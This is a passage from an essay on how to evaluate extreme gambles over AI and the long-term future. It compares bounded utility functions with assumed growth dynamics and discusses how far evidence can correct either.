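Most of this advantage disappears when the gamble is about AI and the long-term future. Whether to count output, lives or total welfare is an ethical question, and the answer can determine the dynamic before anyone looks at data. Someone who counts every life equally has already largely accepted the additive rule. Preferring the logarithm of population means accepting diminishing returns to lives, which is the same kind of judgement that a defender of bounded utility makes.

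The height of a utility bound is also hard to set. MacAskill's question about where ordinary reasoning stops applies to it just as well, and a person who refuses both of Cowen's buttons has to believe that the future is already much of the way to the bound. But someone with a bounded utility function can use it to evaluate a single press without predicting how output will grow over forty doublings or imagining a series of future gambles that may never happen.

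An assumed dynamic has the advantage that evidence can correct it. If annual growth climbs steeply over the next few years, people who assumed steady compounding will have to change their function, whereas no growth figure could show that a bound on utility was in the wrong place. But the evidence is best for modest changes in output over a few years, where the choice of function hardly affects the decision. The choice matters most for a trillion-fold gain, and there a dynamic is no easier to justify than a bound.
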